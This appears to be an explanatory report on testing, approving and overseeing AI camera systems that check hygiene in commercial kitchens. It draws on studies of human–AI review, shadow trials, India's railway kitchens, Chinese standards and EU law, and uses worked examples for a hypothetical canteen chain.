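Showing reviewers where the AI suspects a defect can help them catch its mistakes. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had 48 Siemens factory workers check images of circuit boards with an AI quality score. Some workers also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect. They overruled 96.9% of wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for workers who saw only the score, and took no longer. The heatmap did not have this benefit among 113 radiologists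 looking for lung lesions, who overruled 50.8% of wrong predictions with it and 57.7% without it.

The difference may be that a missing component is obvious once someone points to it, whereas a faint shadow on an X-ray is still hard to interpret. Whether a head is bare is also easy to see, so a box around the head should help a reviewer reject a false alert. A box may help less with a possible food stain on old steel, which is hard to interpret even when marked.

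Faster review can also mean more missed cases. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the average time for two readings of a mammogram from 21 seconds to 13. Specificity rose by 28%, but sensitivity fell by 7%.

*Alert fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from seeing too many false alerts. It is a serious risk when breaches are rare, because false alerts can then far outnumber real ones. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a reviewer who dismissed all 309 of the day's alerts without looking would be right 97% of the time but would miss every breach.

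Even careful reviewers let some errors through. Suppose they confirm 95% of the 90 true alerts in the first example and 5% of the 297 false ones. About 15 of the day's 100 findings would then be false.

### Judging first and planting known cases

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's answers from the start, while the other recorded its own first. The radiologists who answered first took no longer, but they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers after seeing the AI's. Because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, those who saw its answers from the start did slightly better overall. For an audit finding, an independent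 second judgement is probably worth that small loss.

German breast-screening centres have used a version of this method. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 260,739 women whose radiologists used an AI viewer. The radiologist read the images first. If they saw nothing suspicious but the AI rated the images highly suspicious, the viewer showed an alert and marked the area. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also read the images the AI had labelled normal and found 20 cancers in them.

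The chain's hygiene manager could likewise watch a clip and record "breach", "no breach" or "cannot tell" before seeing the system's verdict. The queue should include clips that the system did not flag, because if every clip came from an alert, the manager would already know the verdict. Reviewing unflagged clips would also reveal some of the breaches the system missed.

The chain can measure whether reviewers stay alert by planting cases with known answers. Many airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real baggage. At one European airport, screeners caught 88% of these images on average. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

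The planted cases have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate images from that airport. About 34% of the images had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to spot the fakes could do well on this measure and still miss a real weapon.

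A kitchen chain can avoid most of this problem by reusing real clips that two people and an adjudicator have already labelled. It should plant false alerts as well as breaches, since a reviewer who confirms everything would catch every planted breach. If a reviewer wrongly confirms six of 40 planted false alerts, the estimated error rate is 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 30%. The software must keep planted clips out of the records of the cooks and canteens they show.

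### Appeals and corrections

Some false findings will remain after review, so workers and businesses need a way to challenge them. There is little published guidance on this. Bittsánszky and colleagues note that many papers on digital HACCP do not properly document who has authority to decide or how to handle errors.

A worker should hear about a draft finding before it becomes final, see the clip and the rule, and have a chance to explain what the camera missed. A business that faces an outside audit or a penalty also needs the model version, the threshold and the record of when the camera had a usable view. Someone who was not involved in the original decision should judge any appeal and watch the clip before reading the first reviewer's reasons.

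The chain could allow ten working days to appeal and five to reply, with no penalty in the meantime. If nobody replies in time, the chain should suspend the finding until someone does. The system must keep the clip, with a few minutes of footage on either side, until the appeal period ends. If someone has deleted the footage, the chain should withdraw any finding based only on that footage.

One successful appeal may expose an error that affected many people. If a cook shows that the system mistook a headscarf for uncovered hair, the chain should have someone review every alert and finding about that kind of covering since that model version went live, including those nobody challenged. If the fault is widespread, the chain may also have to suspend the check item.

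The chain then has to trace each false finding, which may have been copied into the worker's file, the canteen's weekly total, the list of kitchens to visit, an auditor's report and the data for training the next model. It should correct each copy and tell everyone who received the finding. Under Shanghai's three-breach rule, removing one false breach could change the penalty for a later one. The original entry should stay in the log, marked as withdrawn, with the date, the reason and the name of the person who withdrew it.

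False passes need correcting too. If a camera pointed at the wall for three weeks, its "no breach" entries for that period should become "not judged", and anyone who relied on them should be told. Workers and businesses have no reason to appeal against a false pass, and some workers will be afraid to challenge a false finding, so a low number of appeals is weak evidence that the system is accurate. The chain should estimate the system's error rates from random samples instead.

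## Trial use in working kitchens and the gap from benchmark scores

The canteen chain can sample its own footage for errors only once the system is running in its kitchens. Until then it has to rely on test scores, which often make a system look better than it will be in daily use.

### Fruit in test images and fruit in front of a camera

Ismail and Malik (2022), in *Real-time visual inspection system for grading fruits using computer vision*, built a low-cost system that grades apples and bananas by appearance. According to Xu and Lu, its accuracy fell from 99.2% on test images to 96.7% on live samples for apples, and from 98.6% to 93.8% for bananas. The share of wrong grades therefore rose more than fourfold for both fruits, from 0.8% to 3.3% for apples and from 1.4% to 6.2% for bananas.

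Models can also run more slowly in use than in benchmarks. The tea-sorting system that Xu and Lu describe processed about 341 frames a second in a computing benchmark, but 11.3 on the small computer installed at the production line. At that slower speed, a kitchen model that processed one frame a second from each camera could serve 11 cameras, while the canteen chain has 80.

Kitchens probably differ from their test sets more than fruit does, because kitchen staff may change their behavior when they notice the camera, for example by putting on a hairnet. Staff also have to be persuaded to act on alerts.

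### Rare breaches and continuous footage

Benchmarks usually contain far more violations than ordinary footage. FoodMonitor has about seven labelled violations in each one-minute clip, and most concern masks, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a system would work in a kitchen where an hour may pass without a violation.

A clearer example comes from a mine, where researchers tested one system on selected events and then ran it live. *MonitorVLM-v2* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to check footage against 35 safety rules. Of the 862 test events, 732 (85%) were violations. The model found 74.7% of the violations and named the right rule for them, with a precision of 87.9%. Those scores imply that it also flagged 75 of the 130 events that contained no violation.

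At a prevalence of 1%, about one in 77 alerts would be correct for a system with the same error rates. The real proportion could be higher, since the 130 events may have been harder than ordinary footage. But violations were rare in the live run, where ten cameras recorded 89 confirmed violations over four months, or roughly one per camera every two weeks.

On continuous footage, a system can also succeed without flagging every clip of a violation, because it has several chances to catch it. Suppose a system flags only half of the one-minute clips that show a bareheaded cook. If its errors were independent, it would still catch 97% of cooks who worked bareheaded for five minutes. False alerts accumulate in the same way. A cook in a hairnet who spends four hours at the bench appears in 240 clips, and a system that wrongly flags 1% of them has a 91% chance of wrongly flagging that cook at least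 once in the shift.

When video is split into one-minute clips, a breach can span two of them. If a cook puts down raw chicken at 11:59:50 and picks up lettuce at 12:00:10, neither clip shows the whole breach. A benchmark whose clips each contain a complete event would not reveal this fault.

### Staff who know someone is watching

The best measurements of how people react to observation come from hand hygiene in hospitals. Livshiz-Riven, Azulay and colleagues (2022), in *The long-term impact of immediate verbal feedback of hand hygiene compliance*, studied an intensive care unit in Israel. Observers in the unit recorded compliance of about 64%. Observers watching discreetly over closed-circuit television recorded about 42%, both before and after the period of in-person observation. The staff knew that someone might be watching on camera, so even 42% may overstate their usual compliance.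 The measurements came from different years, and the last ones overlapped with the pandemic, so observation may not explain the whole gap.

*Video Surveillance of Hand Hygiene* (Sharma, Khandelwal and Mishra, 2019) reports a larger gap at a hospital in Jaipur. In March 2018, direct observers recorded 67% compliance and video reviewers recorded 20%. By August, the figures were 81% and 47%.

Cameras can also change behaviour, though perhaps less than a person in the room does. In Kenyan primary schools, observers saw pupils clean their hands after 60% of toilet visits when cameras were running and 54% when they were not, according to *Video Surveillance Captures Student Hand Hygiene Behavior, Reactivity to Observation*. Some pupils stared at the camera as they washed.

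Feedback may also shift staff effort from one rule to another. The Israeli nurses spoke to staff straight after some of the open sessions and stressed hygiene before aseptic procedures, which must stay free of germs. In the later covert footage, compliance before such procedures had risen from 13% to 52%, but compliance before touching a patient had fallen from 55% to 33%, and the overall rate had not changed. Some of these percentages are based on a few dozen observations, but a canteen that prompts staff about hairnets should still check whether handwashing has slipped.

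A system's sensitivity can fall as staff adapt and the kitchen improves. In an invented example, 80 of 100 breaches are obvious bare heads, of which the system flags 95%, and 20 are loose strands under a cap, of which it flags 40%. Its overall sensitivity is 84%. After a month of prompts, staff rarely work bareheaded, leaving ten obvious breaches and the same 20 subtle ones. The unchanged model's overall sensitivity is now 58%.

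### A shadow trial in the canteens

A shadow trial measures performance under these conditions before anyone acts on the output. Xu and Lu recommend recording predictions while the established controls stay in place, and choosing the threshold in a separate period from the one used to judge it. The canteen chain might follow this invented timetable:

| Stage | Weeks | What the chain does |
|---|---|---|
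| Setting up | 1–2 | Runs the system on live footage, hides the alerts from canteen staff and adjusts the threshold |
| Shadow trial | 3–8 | Freezes the model, rule wording and threshold, keeps the alerts hidden, and compares them with human inspection and sampled footage |
| Limited use | 9–20 | Sends prompts to shift managers in some canteens and measures what happens |

Before week 3, the chain should write down the pass marks, including the lowest acceptable sensitivity and the largest number of false alerts a manager can handle in a shift. If the system fails and the developer changes it, the chain should start a new shadow trial, because adding the new weeks to the old ones would mix results from two different systems.

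During the trial, inspectors visit at random times and record the time and place of each breach without seeing the system's alerts. The chain then compares their records with the alerts. Suppose the inspectors find 40 cases of uncovered hair, of which 30 happened in plain view of a camera and ten out of view. If the system flagged 24, the model's sensitivity for breaches in view is 24 of 30, or 80%, but the system as installed caught only 24 of 40, or 60%. Xu and Lu count an item that the camera never captured as a miss by the inspection system. An auditor who plans to rely on the log needs the 60% figure, while a developer would want the 80% figure.

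Inspectors cannot measure how often breaches normally occur, because cooks tidy up when an inspector walks in. To estimate that rate, reviewers need randomly chosen footage, both flagged and unflagged, from hours without an inspection.

Six weeks is too short to test every check item. If cooks across all 40 canteens go straight from handling raw meat to handling salad about once a week in total, the trial will include only about six cases, and collecting the 59 needed to rule out a 5% miss rate would take more than a year. The chain would have to rely on acted breaches to test that item and limit its use of the system for it.

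The rule that the output changes nothing should have one exception. A reviewer who sees an immediate danger, such as a rat on a tray of food, should report it through the normal channel and note the intervention in the trial log.

### Limited use with a comparison group

A system can pass its shadow trial and still leave many breaches uncorrected. Suppose it flags 90 of 100 breaches, managers open 70 of those prompts in time, and they correct the problem in 60 cases. The system's sensitivity is 90%, but the kitchen has corrected only 60% of its breaches. A better model could add at most a few more corrections, whereas getting managers to act on every prompt could add up to 30.

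To find out whether prompts reduce breaches, the chain could pick 20 canteens, draw lots, and send prompts in ten of them. The cameras run in all 20, so any difference comes from the prompts and not from the presence of a lens. Reviewers who don't know which canteens receive prompts then label random footage from both groups. In this invented result, the figures are the share of clips that show uncovered hair:

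| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canteens with prompts | 1.0% | 0.6% | −0.4 points |
| Canteens without prompts | 1.0% | 0.9% | −0.1 points |

The prompts account for a fall of about 0.3 points. A simple before-and-after comparison would have put their effect at 0.4, because hair covering improved slightly everywhere, perhaps after a training day. The chain should analyse the result by canteen, since groups of ten kitchens can differ a good deal by chance.

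It should not use the number of alerts as the outcome, because alerts also fall when cooks learn to work out of view.

Where a business has too few sites for two groups, Xu and Lu suggest randomised blocks of time. Ghosh, Lacey and colleagues (2011), in *The impact of real-time computerised video analysis and feedback on hand hygiene*, describe a related design from a 28-bed surgical ward with automatic monitors above its sinks. They recorded a week without feedback, gave on-screen feedback for four weeks, added printed reports for five more, and then turned the feedback off for a week. If compliance falls in the last week, the feedback probably caused the earlier gain. One week is a short test, because habits may last longer than that.

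### Alerts from India's railway kitchens

IRCTC, India's railway caterer, has the largest kitchen system with published alert figures, with 2,394 cameras covering more than 800 kitchens. An official told The Indian Express (2026) that the system generates around 350 alerts a day, most often for missing hairnets, and that its "effective error rate" is about 10%.

The same article gives a total of 13,550 tickets for the previous month, or about 450 a day. The lower figure of 350 may be an older or longer average, or the month may have been unusually busy. The war room would need almost 30% more staff capacity to handle 450 tickets a day than 350.

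Either number is low for so many cameras. At 350 alerts a day, each camera produces about one a week, and with 10% of them wrong, it produces a false alert about every ten weeks. If the cameras ran ten hours a day and the system judged one-minute clips, 35 false alerts in 1.4 million clips a day would mean a specificity of about 99.998%. A more ordinary explanation is that the software merges repeated alerts, or that staff delete some before tickets go out. The threshold may also be so high that only the most obvious breaches trigger an alert, in which case the system misses many others.

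Ticket counts in the five zones range from 1,309 in the South to 4,123 in the North. Without the number of kitchens, cameras and working hours in each zone, these counts can't show whether southern kitchens are cleaner. Business Standard's *IRCTC turns to AI-powered monitoring to improve train food hygiene* reports that the war room's dashboard will rank zones and divisions by performance. If the ranking uses alerts, it will need to adjust for differences in kitchens, cameras and hours.

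### Estimating what a system missed

NDTV's *AI To Catch Flies And Cockroaches In Food* interprets the 10% as the share of alerts that are false, which fits the official's example of a hairnet pushed slightly upwards. On that reading, about 315 of each day's 350 alerts are correct. But the figure doesn't measure missed breaches, which checking alerts can't reveal. A system with 315 true alerts would have a sensitivity of 94% if it missed 20 breaches and 14% if it missed 2,000, and the share of false alerts could be the same in both cases.

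The missing number has to come from footage that the system did not flag. The following figures are invented, apart from the 315 true alerts that the official's numbers imply. Suppose that on the same day the system left 100,000 clips unflagged. Reviewers watch 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and find six breaches:

estimated misses = (6 ÷ 3,000) × 100,000 = 200

sensitivity = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + misses) = 315 ÷ (315 + 200) ≈ 61%

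The estimate is rough because it rests on a count of only six. The 95% interval for the number of misses runs from about 73 to 435, which corresponds to a sensitivity between 42% and 81%. The sample would still rule out a claim that the system catches 90% of breaches.

Reviewing 12,000 clips and finding 24 breaches would narrow the range to about 51% to 71%, but would take 200 hours at normal speed instead of 50. Reviewers can save time by sampling more heavily from clips that scored just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be common. They then give each of those clips less weight in the total. They still need to sample some clips with very low scores, to find breaches that the system missed by a wide margin.

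The calculation assumes that each breach fills one clip, that the reviewers make no mistakes and that the breaches are independent. If four of the six breaches came from one kitchen with a badly placed camera, the true range would be wider. The calculation also leaves out breaches that happened off camera.

Neither IRCTC nor the press coverage gives such a figure, but the railways could begin to produce one from their own inspections. In August 2026 the Railway Board told inspection agencies to post the deficiencies they find, according to The Indian Express's *Indian Railways to tighten catering checks, act faster on Rail Madad complaints* (2026). For each deficiency, staff could check whether the cameras had flagged it.

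### Whether the railway's food became cleaner

The same review stressed that warning letters and corrective or deterrent action should follow AI alerts. If every alert led to a letter, the railways would send about 35 unjustified ones a day.

The closest thing to a published outcome is the number of passenger complaints, which fell 5%, from 7,026 in 2023–24 to 6,645 in 2024–25, around the time the system was being introduced. Complaints are a poor measure of kitchen hygiene because passengers can notice problems with the food, such as sour curd, but can't see whether the cooks cover their heads. The Railway Ministry's more recent figure, a complaint rate of 0.0008%, has the same weakness.

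The cameras were also introduced alongside other measures. *Railways Crackdown* lists new base kitchens, branded ingredients, food safety supervisors, staff on trains and QR codes on meal packets, as well as 51.3 million rupees in fines and six cancelled contracts since 2023. Any of these could have reduced complaints, and without a comparison group their effects cannot be separated from those of the cameras.

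The railways are expanding the system anyway. The Board ordered more cameras for storage areas, as well as cameras that pan, tilt and zoom. The East Central Railway zone plans to install cameras in its 62 base kitchens, according to Business Today's *Indian Railways to install AI powered CCTV in pantry cars and kitchens*. If the railways installed them in a random order, the kitchens that didn't have cameras yet could serve as the comparison group at almost no extra cost.

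### Street stalls in Kolkata

A field study of street food used more carefully collected reference answers, though it still left a gap. In *Leveraging Computer Vision and Visual LLMs for Cost-Effective and Consistent Street Food*, Chernikov, Ackermann and colleagues (2025) examined whether AI could fill in a hygiene survey from pictures. Surveyors visited stalls in Kolkata, answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a water tank was cracked, and took photographs and videos. They obtained answers from 244 of 328 selected vendors.

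A detector located handwashing stations, dishwashing areas, bins and water tanks in the images. ChatGPT-4o and two much smaller models, PaliGemma and Florence-2, then answered the survey questions about them. The researchers had trained the two smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. The test used 258 images from 50 vendors kept out of training.

ChatGPT and the surveyors disagreed in 250 of 780 cases, or 32%. A field expert decided the correct answer in those cases. Where the two agreed, Chernikov and colleagues accepted the shared answer without checking it. Scored against this mix of expert decisions and shared answers, ChatGPT did slightly better than the two small models. On the disputed cases alone, the human surveyors had the lowest scores on every measure.

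That result doesn't show how often the surveyors or ChatGPT were right overall. When they gave opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them had to be right, so the surveyors' low score mainly means that the expert sided with ChatGPT more often. If both had missed the same crack in 10% of the 530 cases where they agreed, the study would have counted 53 wrong answers as correct. The small models' scores probably benefited too, since those models had learned from ChatGPT and would tend to repeat its mistakes. Having the expert check a random sample of the agreed cases would have exposed any errors they shared.

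The disputed cases show that human answers need checking. At one stall, a surveyor recorded that a handwashing station had a lid and soap, but the picture showed neither. Chernikov and colleagues attributed the error to fatigue. At another, the surveyor was right and the AI misidentified the dishwashing area. The study covers equipment, which stays still for a photograph. It did not test whether a model can judge what vendors do with their hands, or whether any stall became safer.

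### Deployments that measured an outcome

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial in which kitchens with AI cameras had fewer illnesses or breaches than a comparison group. Zhejiang's falling failure rate and the Indian complaint figures are both comparisons over time. Xu and Lu still list prospective evidence of benefit among the research priorities for food inspection in general.

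The closest results come from other settings and measure detection. In the mine, the system found 89 confirmed violations in four months, while routine manual inspection found 32. The system watched around the clock and the inspectors did not, so the 2.78-fold difference reflects both the model's quality and the extra hours. It doesn't show that the system would beat an inspector watching the same footage. In a fish-processing test that Xu and Lu describe, an imaging system found 73% of parasitic worms in cod, while conventional manual inspection finds about half. The researchers cited the manual figure as a benchmark, and it did not come from a randomised comparison on the same fish.

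Illness would be the most convincing outcome, but it is hard to study because recorded outbreaks are rare. If 1% of canteens had one each year and cameras halved that rate, a year-long trial would need about 4,700 canteens in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even the Indian railways have far too few kitchens for such a trial. Breach rates from independently reviewed footage are a more practical outcome, provided the breaches chosen have a known link to illness.

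### Five levels of evidence

Bittsánszky and colleagues offer a scale for comparing such different studies. They describe it as a set of practical categories, not a formal grading system. The table condenses their rules and applies them to systems for kitchens, food products and the mine, though Bittsánszky and colleagues did not make these placements themselves.

| Level | What the evaluation involved | Systems |
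|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laboratory, simulated or highly curated conditions, with no operational data stream | GUARDEN, on generated images; the fruit grader |
| 2 | Past data from one site, device or narrowly defined dataset | The FoodMonitor models; ChatGPT in the Indonesian kitchens; the Kolkata models |
| 3 | A live run on operational data with alert rules set in advance, for a limited site or period | The mine system; the food-package inspector |
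| 4 | Tests across several sites, seasons, years, devices or clearly separated periods | None |
| 5 | Use within an auditable workflow, with documented human oversight, error handling, corrective action, version control and fallback | None |

A study that meets criteria from two levels goes in the lower one unless it explicitly demonstrates the conditions for the higher one. The Kolkata study, for example, tested models on 50 unseen vendors, which is a feature of Level 4, but it used stored pictures from one survey in one city and never ran them on a live stream.

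India's railway system is not in the table because the scale grades evaluations, and IRCTC has not published one. The system does have human recipients, escalation and a control room, which resemble parts of Level 5. Zhejiang's system, which connects 195,000 merchants, is left out for the same reason. A buyer who treats wide use as strong evidence would rank both systems far above the package inspector, for which there are published counts of hits and misses.

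Xu and Lu object to ladders of this kind. Their own five labels cover similar ground, but they treat them as partly independent questions and warn that strength on one cannot make up for a gap in another. The Kolkata and mine studies support their view. The Kolkata study covered many vendors but had no live run, while the mine study had a live run at a single site, so placing the mine study a level higher hides the Kolkata study's wider coverage. For a purchasing decision, the sites, periods and actions a test covered are more useful to report than its level.

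The ladder is still useful for planning. A six-week shadow trial would put the canteen chain's system at Level 3. Repeating the trial in winter, in canteens with a different camera model, could raise the system to Level 4. To reach Level 5, the chain would also need a record of every version of the AI model and a tested way to return to manual checks when the system fails.

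## Approval, legal duties and checks after each change

After the shadow trial, the canteen chain has to decide what the model's results may be used for. It should decide this separately for each check item, because the same model may detect a blocked sink reliably and do badly on raw meat. The limits should also differ between the four uses.

### An approval table for uncovered hair

The limits below are illustrative. No regulator sets them, and a chain with different kitchens could defend other numbers.

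| Evidence required | Prompt to staff | Choosing visits | Draft audit finding | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for breaches in view (lower end of 95% interval) | 50% | 60% | No limit, if the report states that a missing finding proves nothing | Same as for a draft |
| False alerts | At most 10 a day per canteen | No canteen above twice the average rate | At most 5% of findings wrong after review | At most 1% wrong after review |
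| Fairness between workers | Manager can mute repeated false alerts | No group above twice the average rate | Same | Same |
| Dependence on the evidence | Alert marks the right cook | None | At least 80% of alerts withdrawn when the head is hidden | At least 95% withdrawn |
| Live trial | Six-week shadow trial | Same, with hours of usable view for each canteen | Same, in at least 20 canteens | Independent trials at several businesses |
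| Human check | Shift manager looks at the cook | Hygiene manager adds random visits | Hygiene manager judges the clip first | Inspector confirms the breach |
| **Decision for the hair item** | **Approved** | **Refused for now** | **Refused for now** | **Refused** |

In the trial, the system caught 80% of breaches in view, with a confidence interval of about 61% to 92%. It had scored 95% on stored clips, but the chain should use the live figure because it is lower and closer to daily use. With a specificity of 98% and 250 clips a day, each canteen gets about five false alerts a day. The system therefore meets the requirement for issuing prompts.

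The system fails the requirements for visits and findings because it raises many false alerts about cooks in headscarves and turbans. False alerts about one such cook could put a canteen at the top of the list for visits. The developer has to fix this fault before the system is used for either purpose. If the system is used only for prompts, the shift manager can mute the alerts and check that cook by eye.

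At the high threshold, if reviewers confirm 95% of true alerts and 5% of false ones, about 3% of confirmed findings are wrong. That is within the 5% limit for an internal audit but above the 1% limit for enforcement.

Nobody may cite a day without alerts as evidence that a canteen complied, because the system as installed caught only 60% of the breaches in the trial.

Using the same limits for the first two rows, and assuming that the other items did as well in the trial as on stored clips, the chain might reach these decisions:

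| Check item | Prompt | Choosing visits | Draft finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair restraint worn | Approved | Refused for now | Refused for now |
| Handwashing sink not blocked | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Goes to sink after raw meat | Refused for now | Not requested | Not requested |
| No visible residue at closing | Approved | Approved | Not requested |

The raw-meat item fails even as a prompt until acted breaches add to the six in its test.

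### Chinese rules and standards for kitchen cameras

The chain had to set its own limits. Even in China, where regulators actively promote kitchen cameras, the law mostly concerns whether a kitchen has one. In its reply to Fang Yongxin, the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation says that the city's food safety regulations, revised in 2025, encourage restaurants that sell online to show live kitchen video. A national rule also requires delivery platforms to label each restaurant by whether it has an online kitchen camera. The administration mentions no accuracy requirement for the AI in its reply.

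Shanghai also licenses small restaurants and drinks shops faster if they have such cameras, by checking the site remotely or skipping the site check. This encourages owners to install a camera but not to point it at the worktop.

The technical details are in standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The Xinjiang Administration for Market Regulation's *学校食堂“互联网+明厨亮灶”建设规范* (2024) covers school canteens. The Henan Food Safety Association's *餐饮服务数字智联监管系统建设规范* (2023) covers catering. The Guangdong Organic Agriculture Association's *食品加工生产环境智能识别检测管理系统技术规范* (2022), a draft for comment, covers food factories and shops.

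| | Xinjiang | Henan | Guangdong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary regional standard, in effect since December 2024 | Voluntary association standard | Draft association standard |
| What the AI must recognise | Rodents, misused tools, work clothes and hats, open bins | Caps, masks, behaviour, rats, identity | Work clothes, overflowing bins, faces, falls and others |
| Minimum camera resolution | 2 megapixels | 4 megapixels | None |
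| Minimum time to keep video | 30 days | 7 days | None |
| Limit on detection errors | None | None | Each company's own false-alarm target |

None of the three sets a figure for missed breaches or false alarms, so a camera could meet every numerical requirement in the Xinjiang standard without detecting any rats.

Under the Henan standard, a third party scores the monitoring platform out of 100, with five points for the AI module. The assessors check that the module can capture lapses, analyse them and issue graded warnings, but they have no set of test clips. A platform needs more than 90 points to pass, so one that scored zero for its AI could still pass with 95. The standard's 99% figure is the share of software transactions that must succeed, not the AI's accuracy. The assessment team may include people from the firm that built the system.

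The Guangdong draft comes closest to an accuracy rule. When a system is tested on a set number of samples, its share of correct results must meet the company's own false-alarm target, and repeated checks must give the same result. The company can choose a lenient target, and a system that never raised an alert would meet even a strict target.

Local authorities have had few existing standards to work from. In 2024, drafters of a standard for Nantong, a city in Jiangsu province, reported finding no national, industry, provincial or city standard in force.

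### When the EU AI Act treats a kitchen camera as high-risk

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and it classes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk. Its main duties for these systems do not apply until 2 December 2027, a date set by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which has been in force since July.

Whether a kitchen camera counts as high-risk depends on how the employer uses it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat either monitoring or evaluation as enough to qualify, and count following workplace rules as behaviour. A camera that shows managers which cooks break the hair rule would therefore seem to qualify.

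The draft excludes systems that an employer uses exclusively to meet external legal duties, or purely for safety, as long as the employer does not also use them to judge workers. It also excludes systems that support workers and alert only the worker concerned. A light above the bench that reminds a cook to wear a hairnet would probably be outside the class. An alert to the shift manager might be outside too, because hygiene law requires suitable clothing, but if the chain then used the alerts in staff appraisals, it could no longer make that argument. The draft's examples of worker management include no kitchen camera, so an operator should get legal advice before relying on an exclusion.

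Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out in its summary of the draft. The Commission also interprets "decisions" to include cases where a manager formally decides but relies heavily on the system's output.

Software that compares faces from a ceiling camera with a staff database identifies people biometrically, which puts it in another high-risk class even if the staff know about it. The identity recognition in the Henan standard could therefore create duties in Europe that a hairnet detector would not, because software that only looks for items of clothing does not identify anyone biometrically. Emotion recognition at work, such as labelling a cook "stressed", has been banned since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons.

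The guidelines are not law, but enforcement authorities are likely to use them as a starting point. According to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

Once the duties apply, employers will have to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months and inform workers before using it. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare, but sets no minimum figure. Systems already in use on 2 December 2027 come under these rules only if their design changes significantly after that date. A vendor's new model could therefore bring an old kitchen system under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

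### Data protection and certification

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to kitchen video, because cooks are identifiable even if the system never names them. An employer needs a legal basis for filming, must tell staff what the cameras record and why, and may keep only what that purpose requires. Consent is a weak basis, since few cooks feel free to refuse their employer. An employer will usually need to complete a written impact assessment before monitoring staff constantly. The GDPR also restricts decisions made by software alone that seriously affect a person. National law can go further. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say over monitoring technology.

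Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on video, the chain needs stronger reasons the longer it keeps footage, especially beyond 72 hours, but a cook may need the clip weeks later for an appeal. The chain could keep clips with alerts until the appeal period ends, draw a random sample of the rest for checking, and delete everything else within a few days.

Checking for bias can also involve sensitive data, because a headscarf may reveal a cook's religion. The July amendment widens the permission to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, so that it covers businesses that use AI systems as well as those that build them.

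Certification rests mostly on contracts and voluntary standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 (2015), which accreditation bodies apply to firms that certify management systems, requires competent auditors and leaves the certification decision to people who did not carry out the audit. The International Accreditation Forum's document MD 4 allows remote tools, such as live video, if the auditor and the client agree and the data are secure. Neither document was written to test an AI model's accuracy. An auditor can reasonably sample a camera log as one of the company's own monitoring records, like a thermometer log. A chain that wants the log to replace part of an audit visit should ask its certifier and the scheme owner for written permission.

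### The record to keep for each alert

An auditor, a court or a cook who appeals will want to know how the system reached a particular alert, possibly months after the vendor has replaced the model. The alert itself names the rule, the place, the time and the person. The record adds what someone would need to repeat the check. This is an invented one for the cook chopping lettuce in canteen 12:

| Part | Example |
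|---|---|
| Footage | Bench camera, 14 May, 11:40 to 11:45, and the exact frames the model received |
| Camera | Position and focus last checked on 2 May |
| Model and prompt | Model version 3.2; prompt version 7 |
| Rule | Check item 1, version 4, based on the state's 2022 Food Code |
| Score and threshold | 0.91; threshold 0.80 |
| Original output | The model's text and boxes, unedited |
| Reviewer | The hygiene manager, who recorded "breach" before seeing the verdict |
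| Decision | Confirmed on 15 May; no appeal |
| Corrective action | Manager discarded the lettuce and restocked the hairnets |

The version numbers also let the chain trace a fault. If prompt version 7 left out beards, the hygiene manager can find every alert and pass that depended on it. Beijing's draft standard on video analysis, *视频图像感知智能应用适配技术要求*, includes coding rules for identifying algorithm packages, though it is not specific to kitchens.

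Storage periods have to be long enough to cover the appeals process. The seven days in the Henan standard would run out before the chain's ten-working-day appeal period ends. Xinjiang's 30 days would probably cover both the appeal and the reply. The Xinjiang standard also forbids restaurants from deleting, altering or damaging original data and logs.

Bittsánszky and colleagues warn against adding digital HACCP tools in a way that creates a parallel set of administrative work. The chain should therefore attach the alert record to its existing corrective-action log, so managers don't have to enter the same event twice.

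### Which changes call for a new test

The approval covers the system as the chain tested it, in kitchens as they were at the time. Drift is a later change in performance. *Multimodal AI for Real‐Time Food Safety and Quality* (Chen, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes several causes in food production: models may do worse in a new plant or season, sensors such as electronic noses shift over months, and suppliers and recipes change. A kitchen camera's performance might similarly change as grease builds up on the lens.

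Maintenance alone will not reveal all of them. The Guangdong draft calls for monthly checks of connections and software, and for equipment servicing every three months, but not for a new test of accuracy. It also calls for the system to learn by itself when the things it inspects change abnormally. That is a bad idea for an audit, because a model that retrains itself every night is no longer the one the chain approved, and nobody can reproduce last month's verdict.

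The chain should freeze the system and decide in advance what each change requires:

| Change | Minimum check before normal use resumes |
|---|---|
| Same camera knocked or cleaned | Compare the view with a reference image; film one clip with a hairnet and one without |
| New camera model or position | Film a full set of paired clips in each affected canteen, and run a short shadow trial |
| New uniform or head covering | Film volunteers in the new clothing, both compliant and not |
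| Amended hygiene rule | Rewrite the criterion, relabel the affected clips and test the item again |
| New threshold | Recalculate errors on clips that played no part in choosing it |
| New prompt wording | Test every check item that uses the prompt |
| Vendor model update | Full test of every item, followed by a parallel run |

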